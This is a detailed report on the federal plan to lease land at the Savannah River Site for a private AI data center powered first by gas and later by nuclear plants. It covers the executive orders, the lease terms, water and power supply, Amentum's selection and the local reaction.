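# AI data centers on federal land at the Savannah River Site

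## The site and how it was chosen

In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) selected the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a private AI data center at the Savannah River Site (SRS), a federal nuclear site near Aiken, South Carolina. NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for nuclear weapons. No report of a signed lease had appeared by early December 2026, when *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (Van Brimmer, 2026) still called SRS a "future home for data centers".

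Under the plan, a company would lease federal land and build a data center on it, along with the power plants to run it. NNSA (2026) put the data center at 1 gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, with about 2 GW of on-site generation that would start on natural gas and move to nuclear. DOE had picked four of its sites for such projects a year earlier. SRS is the only one of the four where NNSA, the weapons agency, is running the competition.

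### What the site does

The government built SRS in the 1950s to make material for nuclear weapons, mainly plutonium-239 and tritium. It covers 310 square miles, slightly more than the land area of New York City. According to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026), the site had five reactors and two chemical separations plants, and produced about 36 tonnes of plutonium between 1953 and 1988.

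SRS still processes tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the explosive yield of a warhead. Half of any stock decays in about twelve years, so NNSA has to keep replacing it. Workers extract new tritium from rods that the Tennessee Valley Authority irradiates in its power reactors, and load it into the small reservoirs that go into warheads.

Plutonium work is due to return on a larger scale. NNSA is building the Savannah River Plutonium Processing Facility, which is meant to make at least 50 pits (the plutonium cores of warheads) a year. The main building is the shell left from an abandoned project to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. NNSA has now committed to a budget of $23.5 billion for that building alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

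Decades of plutonium separation at SRS left millions of gallons of highly radioactive liquid in underground tanks. As part of the cleanup, DOE's contractors are turning this waste into glass. A part of the site called L Area also stores used fuel from research reactors in the United States and abroad, according to World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*. A national laboratory, a University of Georgia ecology laboratory and a Forest Service office share the land.

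For most of the period since the Cold War, DOE's cleanup office, the Office of Environmental Management, was the site's landlord. NNSA took over on October 1, 2024, because cleanup will eventually finish, while NNSA's tritium and pit production have no planned end. The landlord controls the land and shared services and hires the company that runs the site day to day. In February 2026 NNSA opened a competition for that management contract, worth an estimated $61.5 billion if it runs its full term of 20 years and four months. The present operator, Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, stays until September 30, 2027 (Bennet 2026, *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027*). A data center developer that signs a lease soon may therefore deal with two site operators before its buildings are finished.

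### Why a developer would want federal land

Electricity is the main constraint on new data centers. Data centers could use roughly 12 percent of US electricity by 2028, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection cited in *DOE picks 4 sites to build data centers on federal land* (Marshall, 2025). A developer that cannot get a large enough grid connection has to find land with room for its own power plant and get permission to build one.

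DOE opened the process in April 2025 with a request for information (RFI), a call for comments. On the RFI's web page, it promoted its sites' existing energy infrastructure, the ability to speed up permits for new generation "such as nuclear", and the research laboratories next door. For SRS, Mondaq's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers* lists grid access and on-site transmission, an established water system and long-distance fiber routes.

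A less obvious attraction of SRS is the data DOE has collected there for decades on soil, earthquakes, floods and groundwater, all of which must be studied before anyone builds a reactor. The files attached to NNSA's *Request for Proposals* refer to a 2011 analysis by Savannah River National Laboratory of where on the site a small modular reactor might go. (A small modular reactor, or SMR, produces up to about 300 megawatts and is designed to be built largely in a factory.) The files also include a memo that shows how such an analysis works, using a mapping program called the Site Selection Modeling System. The program first excludes floodplains, wetlands, woodpecker nests, waste sites, fault lines and sinkholes. It then scores the remaining land against the needs of a particular reactor. The memo's example is a NuScale design that needed 20 acres, an excavation 85 feet deep, 4 million gallons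 of water a day, and transmission lines, roads and rail nearby.

The scoring gave 35 percent of the weight to engineering, 25 percent to geology, 25 percent to human health and 15 percent to ecology. But the test run left out human health, and the program did not yet include the site's plumes of contaminated groundwater. The memo describes the results as hypothetical. The work therefore gives a developer little more than initial data, and a reactor would still need its own siting case.

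Companies are also developing data centers on private land near SRS. Van Brimmer counts 12 projects in the Savannah River basin, with an estimated combined demand of 6,325 megawatts. Google is building outside Augusta, OpenAI plans a very large facility near Savannah, and Meta has a project in Aiken County, which also contains much of SRS. These companies did not need a federal lease, so space alone can't be the reason to choose SRS. The stronger case for the site is the chance to put a large power plant, and eventually reactors, beside the data center on land with a long nuclear history. According to Mondaq's article, the years of weapons production also created "unique regulatory and environmental challenges."

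DOE can lease the land under existing law. In the RFI, DOE (2025) cited section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and a provision of federal property law, 40 U.S.C. 1304(b), as its authority for leases and easements. An easement is a right to use land for some purpose without taking possession of it. Whether a developer got a lease or an easement would depend on the length and terms it wanted. DOE also warned that the developer might have to bear all costs and liabilities of construction and operation, including the cost of any transmission grid upgrades. In its later solicitation for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, DOE (2025) again relied on the Atomic Energy Act.

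### The executive orders

The presidential orders behind the program directed DOE to use that existing leasing power and changed the related permitting rules.

President Biden signed the first order on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. He directed the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find at least three sites on their land where private companies could build large AI data centers, and to lease those sites through a competition. Developers would have to bring enough new clean power to cover their demand and accept security conditions. Development was also to "proceed without raising energy costs for American consumers and businesses", as quoted in Nuclear News' *Data centers planned at four DOE sites* (2025).

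President Trump signed two relevant orders in his first week. *Unleashing American Energy* (January 20, 2025) directed agencies to look for rules that burden domestic energy production, including nuclear power, and to speed up permits. It was not about data centers. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (January 23) made American dominance in AI a stated policy and called for an action plan within 180 days. DOE named the second order, not Biden's, as the policy behind its RFI, although Biden's was still in force when the RFI came out.

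The order of May 23, 2025, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security*, tied AI to reactors on DOE land. Trump directed the energy secretary to choose DOE sites for advanced reactors, aiming to have one running at the first site within 30 months. He also told the secretary to treat AI data centers at DOE facilities as critical defense facilities where appropriate. The order mattered more for a site like SRS than the January orders did, because it made using reactors to power data centers an aim of national security policy.

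*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* followed on July 23, one day before DOE announced its four sites. It covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, along with the power plants, transmission lines and other equipment that serve them. To count as a "qualifying project" and get the order's benefits, a project must meet one of several tests:

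- the sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending
- the project adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load
- the project protects national security
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it

A 1 GW data center passes the load test ten times over.

The permitting changes involve several agencies. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. Trump told agencies to identify categorical exclusions, classes of action that need no detailed study, that could cover qualifying projects. He also set a presumption that federal funding below half of a project's cost does not by itself make the project a major federal action. Projects can be listed on the public dashboard the government uses to track permitting schedules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is to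 revise rules under the air, water and toxic waste laws that slow projects down, and to help developers reuse contaminated land. The Army Corps of Engineers is to consider a standard nationwide permit for building in wetlands and streams. The commerce secretary is to offer financial support, which may include loans, grants or tax incentives.

It is uncertain how much this helps at SRS. The provision on contaminated land looks relevant, because SRS has been on the EPA's Superfund list of the most polluted sites since 1989. The funding presumption probably matters less, because NNSA expects projects to work without federal money and the lease itself is the federal decision that could require an environmental study.

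The July order also revoked Biden's order, including its clean power condition. Amentum's project would start on gas, and gas plants without carbon capture could not have met that condition. Protecting other electricity customers, another aim of Biden's order, remained at least a promise. In July 2026, NNSA justified the on-site plants at SRS partly by saying they would avoid "shifting costs to existing utility customers".

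### From sixteen sites to four

DOE published the RFI on April 7, 2025, with responses due a month later. It listed 16 sites. Five belonged to the nuclear weapons complex: Los Alamos, Sandia, Pantex, the Kansas City plant and SRS. Eight were other national laboratories, and the remaining three were Idaho National Laboratory and the former uranium enrichment plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio. The request was nonbinding, and DOE said it might also consider sites not on the list.

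Judging by its questions, which came in ten categories, DOE had settled little. It asked which sites companies preferred and why, how much land and water they needed, and how long a lease they wanted. It also asked what information they would need to judge a site's suitability for a reactor, and whether they could vary a data center's power use in exchange for a faster grid connection. Other questions covered physical security and cybersecurity, the effects on nearby communities, and cooling in hot, humid places where water is scarce.

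DOE wanted construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027. The law firm Perkins Coie called this goal "ambitious" in *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands*. At SRS, the competition to choose a developer was still open at the end of 2025. NNSA held its information day for bidders on December 9, 2025, and chose a developer to negotiate with seven months later. No lease had been reported by December 2026, and operation by the end of 2027 looks out of reach for a project of this size.

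For some sites, the RFI's appendices mapped plots that a developer could assess, but the entry for SRS named no parcel. A company interested in SRS therefore could not say whether a particular piece of ground would work, which matters a great deal on 310 square miles of former weapons production land. DOE had already chosen SRS by the time NNSA opened the competition on September 30 and announced ten tracts, totaling 3,103 acres or about 1.6 percent of the site.

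On July 24, 2025, DOE selected Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, Paducah and SRS. SRS was the only one of the five weapons-complex sites on the candidate list to be chosen. DOE (2025) reported "enormous interest" in the RFI and said that the responses had helped inform the selection. It described the four sites as "well-situated" for large data centers, new power generation and other infrastructure, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright added that they could strengthen the grid and national security and reduce energy costs. These reasons would apply to almost any large DOE site with a good grid connection, and they do not explain why DOE chose SRS but not, for example, Pantex.

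The files of the SRS competition contain a more specific reason. According to a summary of one document, DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy evaluated the department's sites for data centers combined with nuclear power, and SRS scored highly. NNSA attributed the score to ample land, a low hazard profile and existing nuclear facilities nearby. This fits what DOE was looking for, and it is the best evidence that someone compared the sites by a common standard. But the office's job is to promote nuclear energy, and the standard included suitability for reactors, so a site could score well and still be a mediocre place for a data center that will run on gas for its first years. "Low hazard" also seems to conflict with the contamination at SRS, unless it refers to hazards such as earthquakes and floods, which the summary does not specify.

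DOE's announcement does not score or rank the 16 sites, give the weight of each criterion, or give a reason for rejecting any of the other twelve. The summary of the nuclear office's evaluation gives no number for SRS and no date, so it does not establish that the evaluation came before the July decision or influenced it.

Later events at the other sites suggest that the July list was not a firm ranking by merit. *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds, August 2026) reports that DOE solicited proposals for Oak Ridge, decided not to accept them, and turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio. Paducah, the Kentucky site, is one of the four on the list, and *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (ABC News, 2026) describes a data center and gas complex planned there. Ohio has none of the four sites, but it does have Portsmouth, which DOE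 passed over in July 2025.

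## What the solicitation offered and required

NNSA opened the SRS competition on September 30, 2025, with a request for proposals (RFP) numbered RFP-AI-1. NNSA was offering land, although agencies usually issue an RFP to buy something. The winner would develop the project at its own expense and use it mostly for commercial AI work. None of DOE's four solicitations includes a purchase of goods or services, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*.

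NNSA posted the RFP, its appendices and several rounds of questions and answers on SAM.gov, the government's procurement site. For many of the finer terms, including those on rent, bonds and water, this section relies on automated summaries of NNSA's files on Sweetspot, a procurement-tracking site. Such summaries can omit conditions or misstate numbers, and they differ from Perkins Coie's account on the size of the lease and the number of power lines. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which opened the Oak Ridge competition on the same day, is a useful check. Its terms don't apply at SRS, but they show how DOE handled many of the same matters.

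### The land and the lease

NNSA expected to lease about 450 of the 3,103 acres in its ten tracts, according to the summary of the RFP's land appendix, while Perkins Coie gives a range of 250 to 450. A 450-acre lease would cover about 15 percent of the tracts and 0.2 percent of SRS. Bidders could therefore choose which land to propose, and NNSA was also willing to negotiate over other locations on the site. DOE offered about 44,000 acres in Idaho, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025), and about 245 acres at Oak Ridge.

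The appendix gives the area, perimeter and elevation of each tract, and a map file gives the coordinates. The appendix also refers bidders to DOE's data on soil and geology, and to information on contamination plumes and archaeological remains.

The size of the lease limits the kind of power plant a developer can build. Solar farms usually need at least five acres per megawatt, so panels covering all 450 acres would produce, at their peak, less than a tenth of the power a 1 GW data center uses. Gas plants and reactors fit much more easily.

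A lease could run for up to 50 years, which is long for a data center but suits a reactor. DOE's solicitations anticipated that a data center would operate for "10 or more years". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission initially licenses a power reactor for up to 40 years, and the owner also needs time to build and dismantle it.

NNSA offered the property "as-is/where-is", meaning that it did not promise the land was fit for the purpose. The tenant takes on the cost of preparing the land and much of the risk of finding something unexpected in it. This clause is routine for an ordinary industrial plot, but the groundwater at SRS is contaminated, so a bidder would want to investigate a tract before setting a price. Bidders asked NNSA about groundwater contamination, drilling new wells and installing septic systems.

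### New power as a condition

NNSA would not consider a proposal that lacked new power generation. It accepted three kinds of project:

- an integrated project, with a data center and its power supply developed together
- a phased integrated project, in which the parts come into service at different times
- an energy project, with power generation only

A data center company and an energy company could apply separately, but they had to show a clear link between their projects and a timeline for connecting them. The Department of Energy gave an example of the phased option at Oak Ridge, in which a developer quickly builds a data center that runs on grid power, then expands it and adds new generation in a second phase.

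In its answers to bidders, NNSA said it would consider non-nuclear generation, although ExchangeMonitor's *Feds share more data on Savannah River SMR, data center solicitation* (2025) describes the plan as a data center powered by a small modular reactor. NNSA also said that a data center could buy grid power in the interim and would not have to buy from a new reactor on the site. In Augusta Business Daily's *SRS and AI/Data projects*, Robbie Bennett, who heads the SRS Community Reuse Organization, a local economic development group, listed small reactors and natural gas plants among the options. He argued that DOE land could make nuclear permitting "a little bit faster" without skipping any steps.

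NNSA needed this flexibility because data centers and reactors take such different amounts of time to build. According to Perkins Coie, DOE expected a data center to take six to 18 months to develop and one to two years to build, for a total of 1.5 to 3.5 years. For the power plant, DOE asked only for a schedule in line with good commercial practice for the technology. The law firm says new nuclear plants take far longer to build than near-term data centers, although it thinks smaller reactors might be faster.

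A developer could therefore satisfy the rule with a data center that runs for years on gas or grid power and a reactor that is only planned. Whether anyone then builds the reactor would depend on the deadlines and penalties in the lease.

### What the developer must do and pay for

The developer has to finance, design, build, own, operate and eventually remove everything on the leased land. Projects had to be viable without direct federal money, but NNSA left open the possibility of federal loans through DOE's Office of Energy Dominance Financing.

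NNSA required each bidder to propose a rent, with separate rates for the development, construction and operating periods, and to justify the rates with its own analysis. The bidder also had to pay for an appraisal. Separate rates make sense for a project that earns nothing until the first computers are running, but they make bids harder to compare, because a bidder could offer a high rent for the operating years and pay little if the project never began operating.

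NNSA also required a decommissioning bond, which guarantees money to clear the site if the company fails to do it. The amount depends on what the company proposes to build. Removing a reactor, with its radioactive parts and used fuel, would cost much more than removing a data center or gas plant.

The Oak Ridge terms show how extensive the duty to restore land can be. There, the tenant must survey the vegetation, wildlife, soil and water before building. When the lease ends, it must remove any structures DOE wants removed and return the land to its original condition, at its own expense. Monitoring of the restored land typically lasts more than five years. DOE can instead keep some or all of the buildings without paying for them, so a lender has little reason to count on their value after the lease.

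Before building at SRS, a developer needs approvals from several bodies:

- **Environmental review.** The developer is responsible for the work of complying with the National Environmental Policy Act.
- **Historic preservation review.** The National Historic Preservation Act requires federal agencies to consider the effects of a project on historic and archaeological sites.
- **State permits.** NNSA referred bidders to the South Carolina Department of Environmental Services, including for questions about particular cooling systems.
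- **A grid connection agreement.** The developer has to negotiate this with the utility. Dominion Energy South Carolina gave bidders a contact for the purpose.
- **A Site Use Permit.** This is SRS's internal approval for any activity on a tract of its land, so it covers early fieldwork as well as construction.

Bidders also asked about tree clearing, road changes, routes for very heavy loads and easements for fiber lines. Separate rules covered ownership, access and network connections.

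The order of these approvals affects how soon construction can start. At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy could either finish the environmental review before signing a lease or sign one that depended on the review's outcome. Until the review was complete, a developer could generally prepare permit applications, engineering studies and designs, but could not build or disturb the ground. If NNSA follows the same practice, a developer with a signed lease at SRS might still have to wait for the review before starting construction.

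President Trump's July 2025 permitting order was meant to shorten this stage. But Perkins Coie found no sign that the solicitations offered substantial exemptions from federal permitting, and called the extent of fast-tracking "a critical unanswered question".

### How NNSA would judge the proposals

NNSA (2025) named three criteria when it announced the competition: technological readiness, financial viability, and detailed plans for completing regulatory and permitting requirements. It did not say how much each would count. All three concern whether a company can deliver the project. This emphasis makes sense because a developer that ran out of money halfway would leave NNSA with an unfinished building on a weapons site.

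At Oak Ridge, DOE listed five factors: the project description, the project plan, the return to the government, the company's organization and past performance, and its financial capability. NNSA must have considered the return to the government in some form too, since it asked each bidder to propose and defend a rent, but rent is not among its three announced criteria.

NNSA's form for past projects required bidders to give the type of generation, the rated capacity, the cost and financing, any agreements to sell the output, and workplace injury rates. Most of these questions fit a power plant better than a data center, which suggests that NNSA was looking for experience with power generation. A company that had only built data centers would probably have needed an energy partner to answer them well.

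NNSA also wanted to identify ways for the developer to work with Savannah River National Laboratory on research into new reactors and data centers, particularly on the reactor fuel cycle.

### The power already there

The existing electricity supply at SRS is small compared with the proposed load. The summary of the land appendix lists three 115-kilovolt lines, a 20-megawatt biomass plant, and two planned 75-megawatt solar plants. Perkins Coie counts four lines and adds that the solar plants will have batteries and commercial owners, and will stand on land leased from DOE. Leasing SRS land to a private power company is therefore not new, though a data center with its own power plants is a much larger undertaking.

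Together, the biomass and solar plants would have a rated capacity of 170 megawatts, or 17 percent of a 1 GW load. If the solar plants produced a quarter of their rated output over a year, which is typical, all three plants would average only about 58 megawatts, or 6 percent of the load. The data center might not get all of that power, because the biomass plant is part of the site's own power system.

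The lines would not supply the remaining power. A 115-kilovolt line typically carries 100 to 200 megawatts, so even four of them would fall short of 1 GW, and they already supply SRS. Oak Ridge, by contrast, has 500-kilovolt lines nearby. At SRS, grid power could supply a first phase of perhaps a few hundred megawatts, if the utility had that much to spare. A full 1 GW would need new transmission lines or power plants. The rule on new generation thus required bidders to provide something that a project of this size would have needed anyway.

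Perkins Coie considers grid connection and access to transmission the largest potential weakness of big new power plants. A plant that serves only the data center next to it avoids some of that problem, but the developer would still want a grid connection for backup and for selling surplus power.

### Water from the Savannah River

SRS has a system of pumps and pipes that draws water from the Savannah River, and NNSA presented it to bidders as an asset. At the December information day, a speaker gave the permitted withdrawal in "million gallons per minute". NNSA later corrected the unit to millions of gallons per month and put the rate at about 250,000 gallons a minute, or about 360 million gallons a day.

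The corrected figure is still very large. Georgia Power, the biggest water user in Georgia, has permits to take 277 million gallons a day from the Savannah, according to Van Brimmer. (His figure for three South Carolina utilities, 102,500 million gallons a day, is 285 times the SRS figure and is probably a monthly total as well.)

Two summaries differ on whether 250,000 gallons a minute is the amount the system can withdraw or the amount the permit allows. Either way, it is an upper limit and a poor guide to how much water SRS takes now or how much a data center would need. For example, Plant McIntosh, a gas plant downstream, has a permit that allows 70 million gallons a day but consumes about 6 million. Power plants also return part of the water they withdraw, so even actual withdrawals overstate the loss to the river.

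The pumps are therefore unlikely to be the main constraint. The NuScale reactor design in the SRS siting memo needed 4 million gallons a day, about 1 percent of what the system can deliver. The river's supply in a dry year is a more serious constraint, since many other users also draw on it. Bidders also asked how NNSA would divide the water among tenants, how reliable the pumps were and who would control them.

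Environmental groups are worried about the combined water demand from data centers in the river basin. Van Brimmer reports that academic experts estimate the planned facilities will consume at least 20 million gallons a day, mostly through the power plants that supply them. Tonya Bonitatibus, the executive director of Savannah Riverkeeper, expects power plants to need more and more water. "I'm not sure where they think the water is going to come from," she told him. She was talking about the whole basin, and her concern would apply even if SRS used less than its full allowance.

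The usual reply is that newer data centers use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water. This greatly reduces the water a data center takes directly, but the chillers and fans need more electricity, and generating that electricity often takes water too. *How much water will Effingham's OpenAI data center need?* (Landers 2026) cites experts who say that using less water at OpenAI's planned facility near Savannah means using more at power plants elsewhere.

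At SRS the power plants would be on the same leased land as the data center, so much of that extra water use would stay on the site. The developer would have to include the water used by its own generators when calculating any savings from closed-loop cooling. A reactor with cooling towers usually evaporates more water per unit of electricity than a modern gas plant. A useful estimate would have to cover the data center and power plants together, and list water consumed separately from water withdrawn.

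### A deadline that moved

NNSA first asked for proposals by 5 p.m. on December 5, 2025, a little over nine weeks after it issued the RFP. It extended the deadline by five weeks, to 5 p.m. Eastern time on January 9, 2026, according to the procurement tracker Starbridge. It held its information day for bidders on December 9, four days after the original deadline.

*RFP for Savannah River data centers closed, proposals being assessed* (Salem, 2026) gives December 5 as the closing date, but a copy of NNSA's notice dated December 1 and a later version dated December 22 both show the January deadline. If the December 1 date is right, NNSA moved the deadline before December 5.

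The notices give no reason for the extension. The most likely reason is that bidders still lacked information they needed. ExchangeMonitor reported on December 5, the original deadline, that NNSA had just released more details about the land. The correction to the water figure and further answers to bidders came later. The federal government shutdown, which began the day after NNSA issued the RFP and lasted until November 12, may have contributed to the delay.

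A department-wide pause may have moved the SRS deadline, though it would probably have moved the Oak Ridge deadline too. According to a summary of DOE's notice for the Oak Ridge competition, DOE had temporarily paused all its solicitations for AI and energy projects on its land while it reviewed them. The summary does not date the pause, and Oak Ridge seems to have kept to its schedule. *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors* (Akers, 2025), presented on December 4, gives December 1 as the date Oak Ridge responses had been due, as DOE had planned in September.

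By late January, DOE was assessing the SRS proposals, field office manager Michael Mikolanis told a conference. An NNSA spokesperson would not tell Salem when to expect a decision. NNSA announced its choice on July 20, 2026, just over six months after the final deadline.

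## The companies interested and the project selected

Many companies looked into the SRS offer, but the only bidder known by name is the winner, Amentum. NNSA has not disclosed how many proposals it received.

### Who showed interest

Companies first showed interest by answering DOE's nonbinding RFI in spring 2025, but DOE did not say how many of the replies concerned SRS.

NNSA's information day in December 2025 is better evidence of interest in the site because it covered only SRS. According to the summary of NNSA's attendance list, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle took part. So did NextEra Energy Resources and Southern Company, two of the country's largest power companies, and Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. Construction firms, consultancies, universities and local officials also attended.

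The event was a webinar, though, so attending took little effort. Some companies probably attended to find partners or sell equipment, and the Aiken Chamber of Commerce was also on the list. Google and Meta already had their own projects near SRS.

Much less is known about the actual bids. Salem's January 2026 report gives neither the number of bids nor the bidders' names. NNSA later called the process competitive, which suggests several bids, but an agency can hold an open competition and receive only one. If NNSA had no other serious bidder, it would have less leverage in negotiating the rent.

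### Amentum's selection

Rumors of a selection circulated at a congressional event on nuclear cleanup on July 15, 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA picks Amentum to potentially develop Savannah River data center*. NNSA announced its choice five days later.

Amentum is an engineering and services contractor based in Chantilly, Virginia. Amentum (2026) reported a workforce of about 50,000 people in more than 70 countries. It is a long-time DOE contractor that already works at SRS and leads cleanup teams at Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge, according to Exchange Monitor's *Earnings rise, revenue dips at Amentum* (2026).

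Amentum's nuclear work brings in about $2 billion a year, roughly a seventh of its revenue. Chief executive John Heller told investors that only about a quarter of that $2 billion comes from helping to design and build new reactors (*Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The company also does engineering for large data center operators. It mostly designs, manages and runs facilities for other owners, so a project that the developer must finance and own differs from its usual work.

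Amentum won the right to negotiate a phased lease, under which land and rights would pass to it in stages. NNSA could hold back the land for reactors until a reactor project was ready, and Amentum would not have to pay for that land in the meantime. NNSA stated that the selection "does not constitute a final lease award". A lease also depends on permits, safety and security evaluations, and other federal approvals. NNSA announced no tract, rent or construction schedule.

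### The consortium

Amentum leads a group of companies, but only one other member is known. DC BLOX (2026), an Atlanta company that builds data centers and fiber networks in the Southeast, announced on July 20 that it had joined as a digital infrastructure partner. Its 12 data center campuses, some still in development, total 470 megawatts. The SRS data center would have more than twice that capacity.

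DC BLOX also mentioned "other prominent energy partners" without naming them. NNSA presumably knows who they are, because most of the questions on its form for past projects were about power plants. The public doesn't yet know who would build the gas plant, supply the reactors or own either of them.

The consortium has not named a tenant for the data center either. This is a serious gap, because lenders usually want a large customer committed before they finance a building of this size. Google is a plausible candidate because it attended the information day and supports nuclear power in the state. World Nuclear News lists it with DC BLOX, the steelmaker Nucor and the manufacturer Milliken as a founding member of the Palmetto Nuclear Coalition, which promotes nuclear power in South Carolina, though membership does not commit Google to renting a gigawatt of computing.

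Amentum has partnerships with two reactor companies, Westinghouse and Rolls-Royce. Westinghouse offers the AP1000, a reactor of about 1.1 GW, and the smaller AP300. Rolls-Royce is developing a small modular reactor for several European countries. Heller described both partnerships in August 2026 but did not connect either to SRS.

### From gas to nuclear

NNSA described the power supply as about 2 GW of generation "consisting of natural gas bridging to nuclear energy". It did not say how much of each the site would have, or what would happen to the gas plants once reactors were running. NEI Magazine describes a permanent switch to nuclear, which would mean 2 GW of reactors replacing 2 GW of gas. But NNSA's wording would also fit 1 GW of gas followed by 1 GW of nuclear, with both kept in service.

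The plants could produce about twice the power the data center needs. NNSA said that it and Amentum intended to increase "the availability of power to the grid", so at least some of the surplus is for sale. Some of it would also serve as backup. If the site had two 1 GW reactors, for example, one could shut down for refueling while the other kept the data center running.

Selling a full gigawatt would require new transmission lines and raise legal questions. In *DOE Claims to Pursue Gas-& Nuke-Fueled Data Center at SRS* (2026), the watchdog group Savannah River Site Watch asked whether the plants would compete with the utilities Dominion and Santee Cooper, and what role South Carolina's Public Service Commission would have. NNSA's announcement did not answer either question.

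NNSA and Amentum have not said where the project's gas would come from. A modern gas plant burns roughly 150 million cubic feet a day for each gigawatt it generates around the clock, so 2 GW would need about 300 million.

One possible source is an expansion of the Southern Natural Gas pipeline system, which Kinder Morgan and Southern Company jointly own. Kinder Morgan's *South System Expansion 4 Project Fact Sheet* (2025) lists a capacity of up to 1.3 billion cubic feet a day and a cost of about $3.5 billion, with deliveries as far as Aiken and Savannah. According to Southern Natural Gas' *South System Expansion 4 FAST 41 Initiation Notice*, most of the work is laying new pipe beside existing lines and adding compressors, along about 291 miles of the system.

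Plants at SRS running at 2 GW would use nearly a quarter of that new capacity. Neither company has linked the expansion to SRS, and pipeline owners usually sell most of the capacity on a new line before building it. Amentum might therefore need another expansion, as well as a connecting line to the site.

The plants will also take time to build. Georgia Power expects the first new turbine at its Plant McIntosh to start between 2029 and 2031, according to Van Brimmer. Georgia Power already has a site, a river permit and a gas supply there. Amentum has no lease yet, so it would find it hard to have a large gas plant running at SRS by 2030.

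NNSA has not said who would license the reactors. A privately owned reactor that sells electricity normally needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. DOE can authorize some reactors on its own land, and President Trump's May 2025 order on reactors encouraged it to use that authority. But a plant selling hundreds of megawatts to the public grid would closely resemble an ordinary commercial plant, so the commission seems more likely to license the reactors.

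The size of the reactors is also unclear. *Accelerating America's Small Modular Reactor Moment* (2026), an article promoting Amentum on the American Nuclear Society's website, treats the SRS project as part of the growing market for small reactors. Reaching 2 GW would take seven 300-megawatt reactors. But Heller told investors that the administration wanted ten more gigawatt-scale plants under construction by 2030 and that the SRS project could supply "2 or more of those 10", which suggests large reactors.

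Starting construction in 2030 would be fast for a project with no lease, no named reactor design and no license application. The two newest reactors at Plant Vogtle, across the river from SRS, are AP1000s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed them in 2012, and they entered service in 2023 and 2024. If Amentum started two reactors in 2030 and finished them in half the time Vogtle's took, they would begin running around 2036. Until then, the data center would depend on gas or the grid.

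### What Amentum told investors

On August 11, 2026, Heller told investors that Amentum's consortium would build and operate a "multi-gigawatt nuclear facility" and AI data centers. His description did not mention gas, although Amentum's press release three weeks earlier had said that the data center would initially run on gas. He also said that DOE had selected Amentum "to lead development" of the project, whereas NNSA had said the selection was "to enter negotiations".

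Heller was presenting the company's nuclear business at the time, which may explain the emphasis. He acknowledged that the project was at an early stage, with the financial framework still under negotiation with DOE. The first steps, he said, were to agree on the lease and write a business plan. He described a "decades-long project" that would take years to affect the company's results.

Heller expected the project to bring Amentum more than $1 billion in revenue over its life, in line with a typical 2 GW nuclear project. Such projects usually bring in only tens of millions of dollars a year during planning and design, and several times more once construction starts. Amentum also expected options to take a stake in the finished facility. A stake would earn it money from sales of electricity and tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and price their models' output.

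A billion dollars is a small part of what the project would cost, though it is a lot for engineering and management. DOE's similar project at Paducah, Kentucky, a 1.8 GW data center with its own gas plant and batteries, is priced at $100 billion. At the same cost per gigawatt, the SRS project would cost about $55 billion, not including any reactors. Amentum can't pay for that alone. Its stock market value is about $5 billion, and in August it expected free cash flow of $525 million to $575 million for the year. Either the unnamed partners include a very wealthy investor, or Amentum still has to find one.

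Amentum's latest news is its annual results, published on November 23, 2026, which reported revenue of $13.8 billion and net income of $338 million for the fiscal year (Amentum, 2026). These headline figures don't show how the lease talks are going.

### Who would pay for the power

NNSA said the project was consistent with the Trump administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to keep the cost of powering data centers off other customers' electricity bills. The reasoning is that if a data center has its own power plants, the local utility does not have to build new ones and spread the cost among all its customers.

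This works best for a data center that stays off the grid, and the SRS project probably won't. It may buy grid power at first, and it would need lines for backup power and for selling its surplus. Other customers would be protected only if the utility charged the developer the full cost of these services, and NNSA has not published any terms that would require this. But the project could lower prices in the region if it did sell a gigawatt of surplus power.

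The pledge also covers electricity customers, not taxpayers. SRS Watch doubted that utility customers would be spared the costs and suspected that DOE "mostly aims to saddle the taxpayer with costs". NNSA's rule against relying on direct federal money weakens this claim, but taxpayers could still lose money if the developer defaulted on a federal loan.

### The local response

Local politicians and business groups mostly welcomed the selection. Charlie Hartz, a Republican state representative from Aiken, called the project "potentially one of the largest economic projects in state history" in Exchange Monitor's *Local groups split on Savannah River Site data center* (2026). Will Williams, who heads the Western SC Economic Development Partnership, expected it to attract other technology and manufacturing companies.

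Part of the enthusiasm comes from the history of SRS. The site faced possible closure in the early 1990s, so people whose jobs depend on it have good reason to want new missions there. Before the selection, Robbie Bennett of the SRS Community Reuse Organization hoped the project would prove the business case for new reactors. But he told Augusta Business Daily that he would "hate to see this project, this opportunity, come in" without its full economic effect on the region.

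Bennett's worry is reasonable, because data centers employ few people once they are built. Meta promised about 100 jobs at its data center in Aiken County. Construction and the power plants would bring more jobs, especially if the reactors went ahead, but neither NNSA nor Amentum gave a job estimate when they announced the selection.

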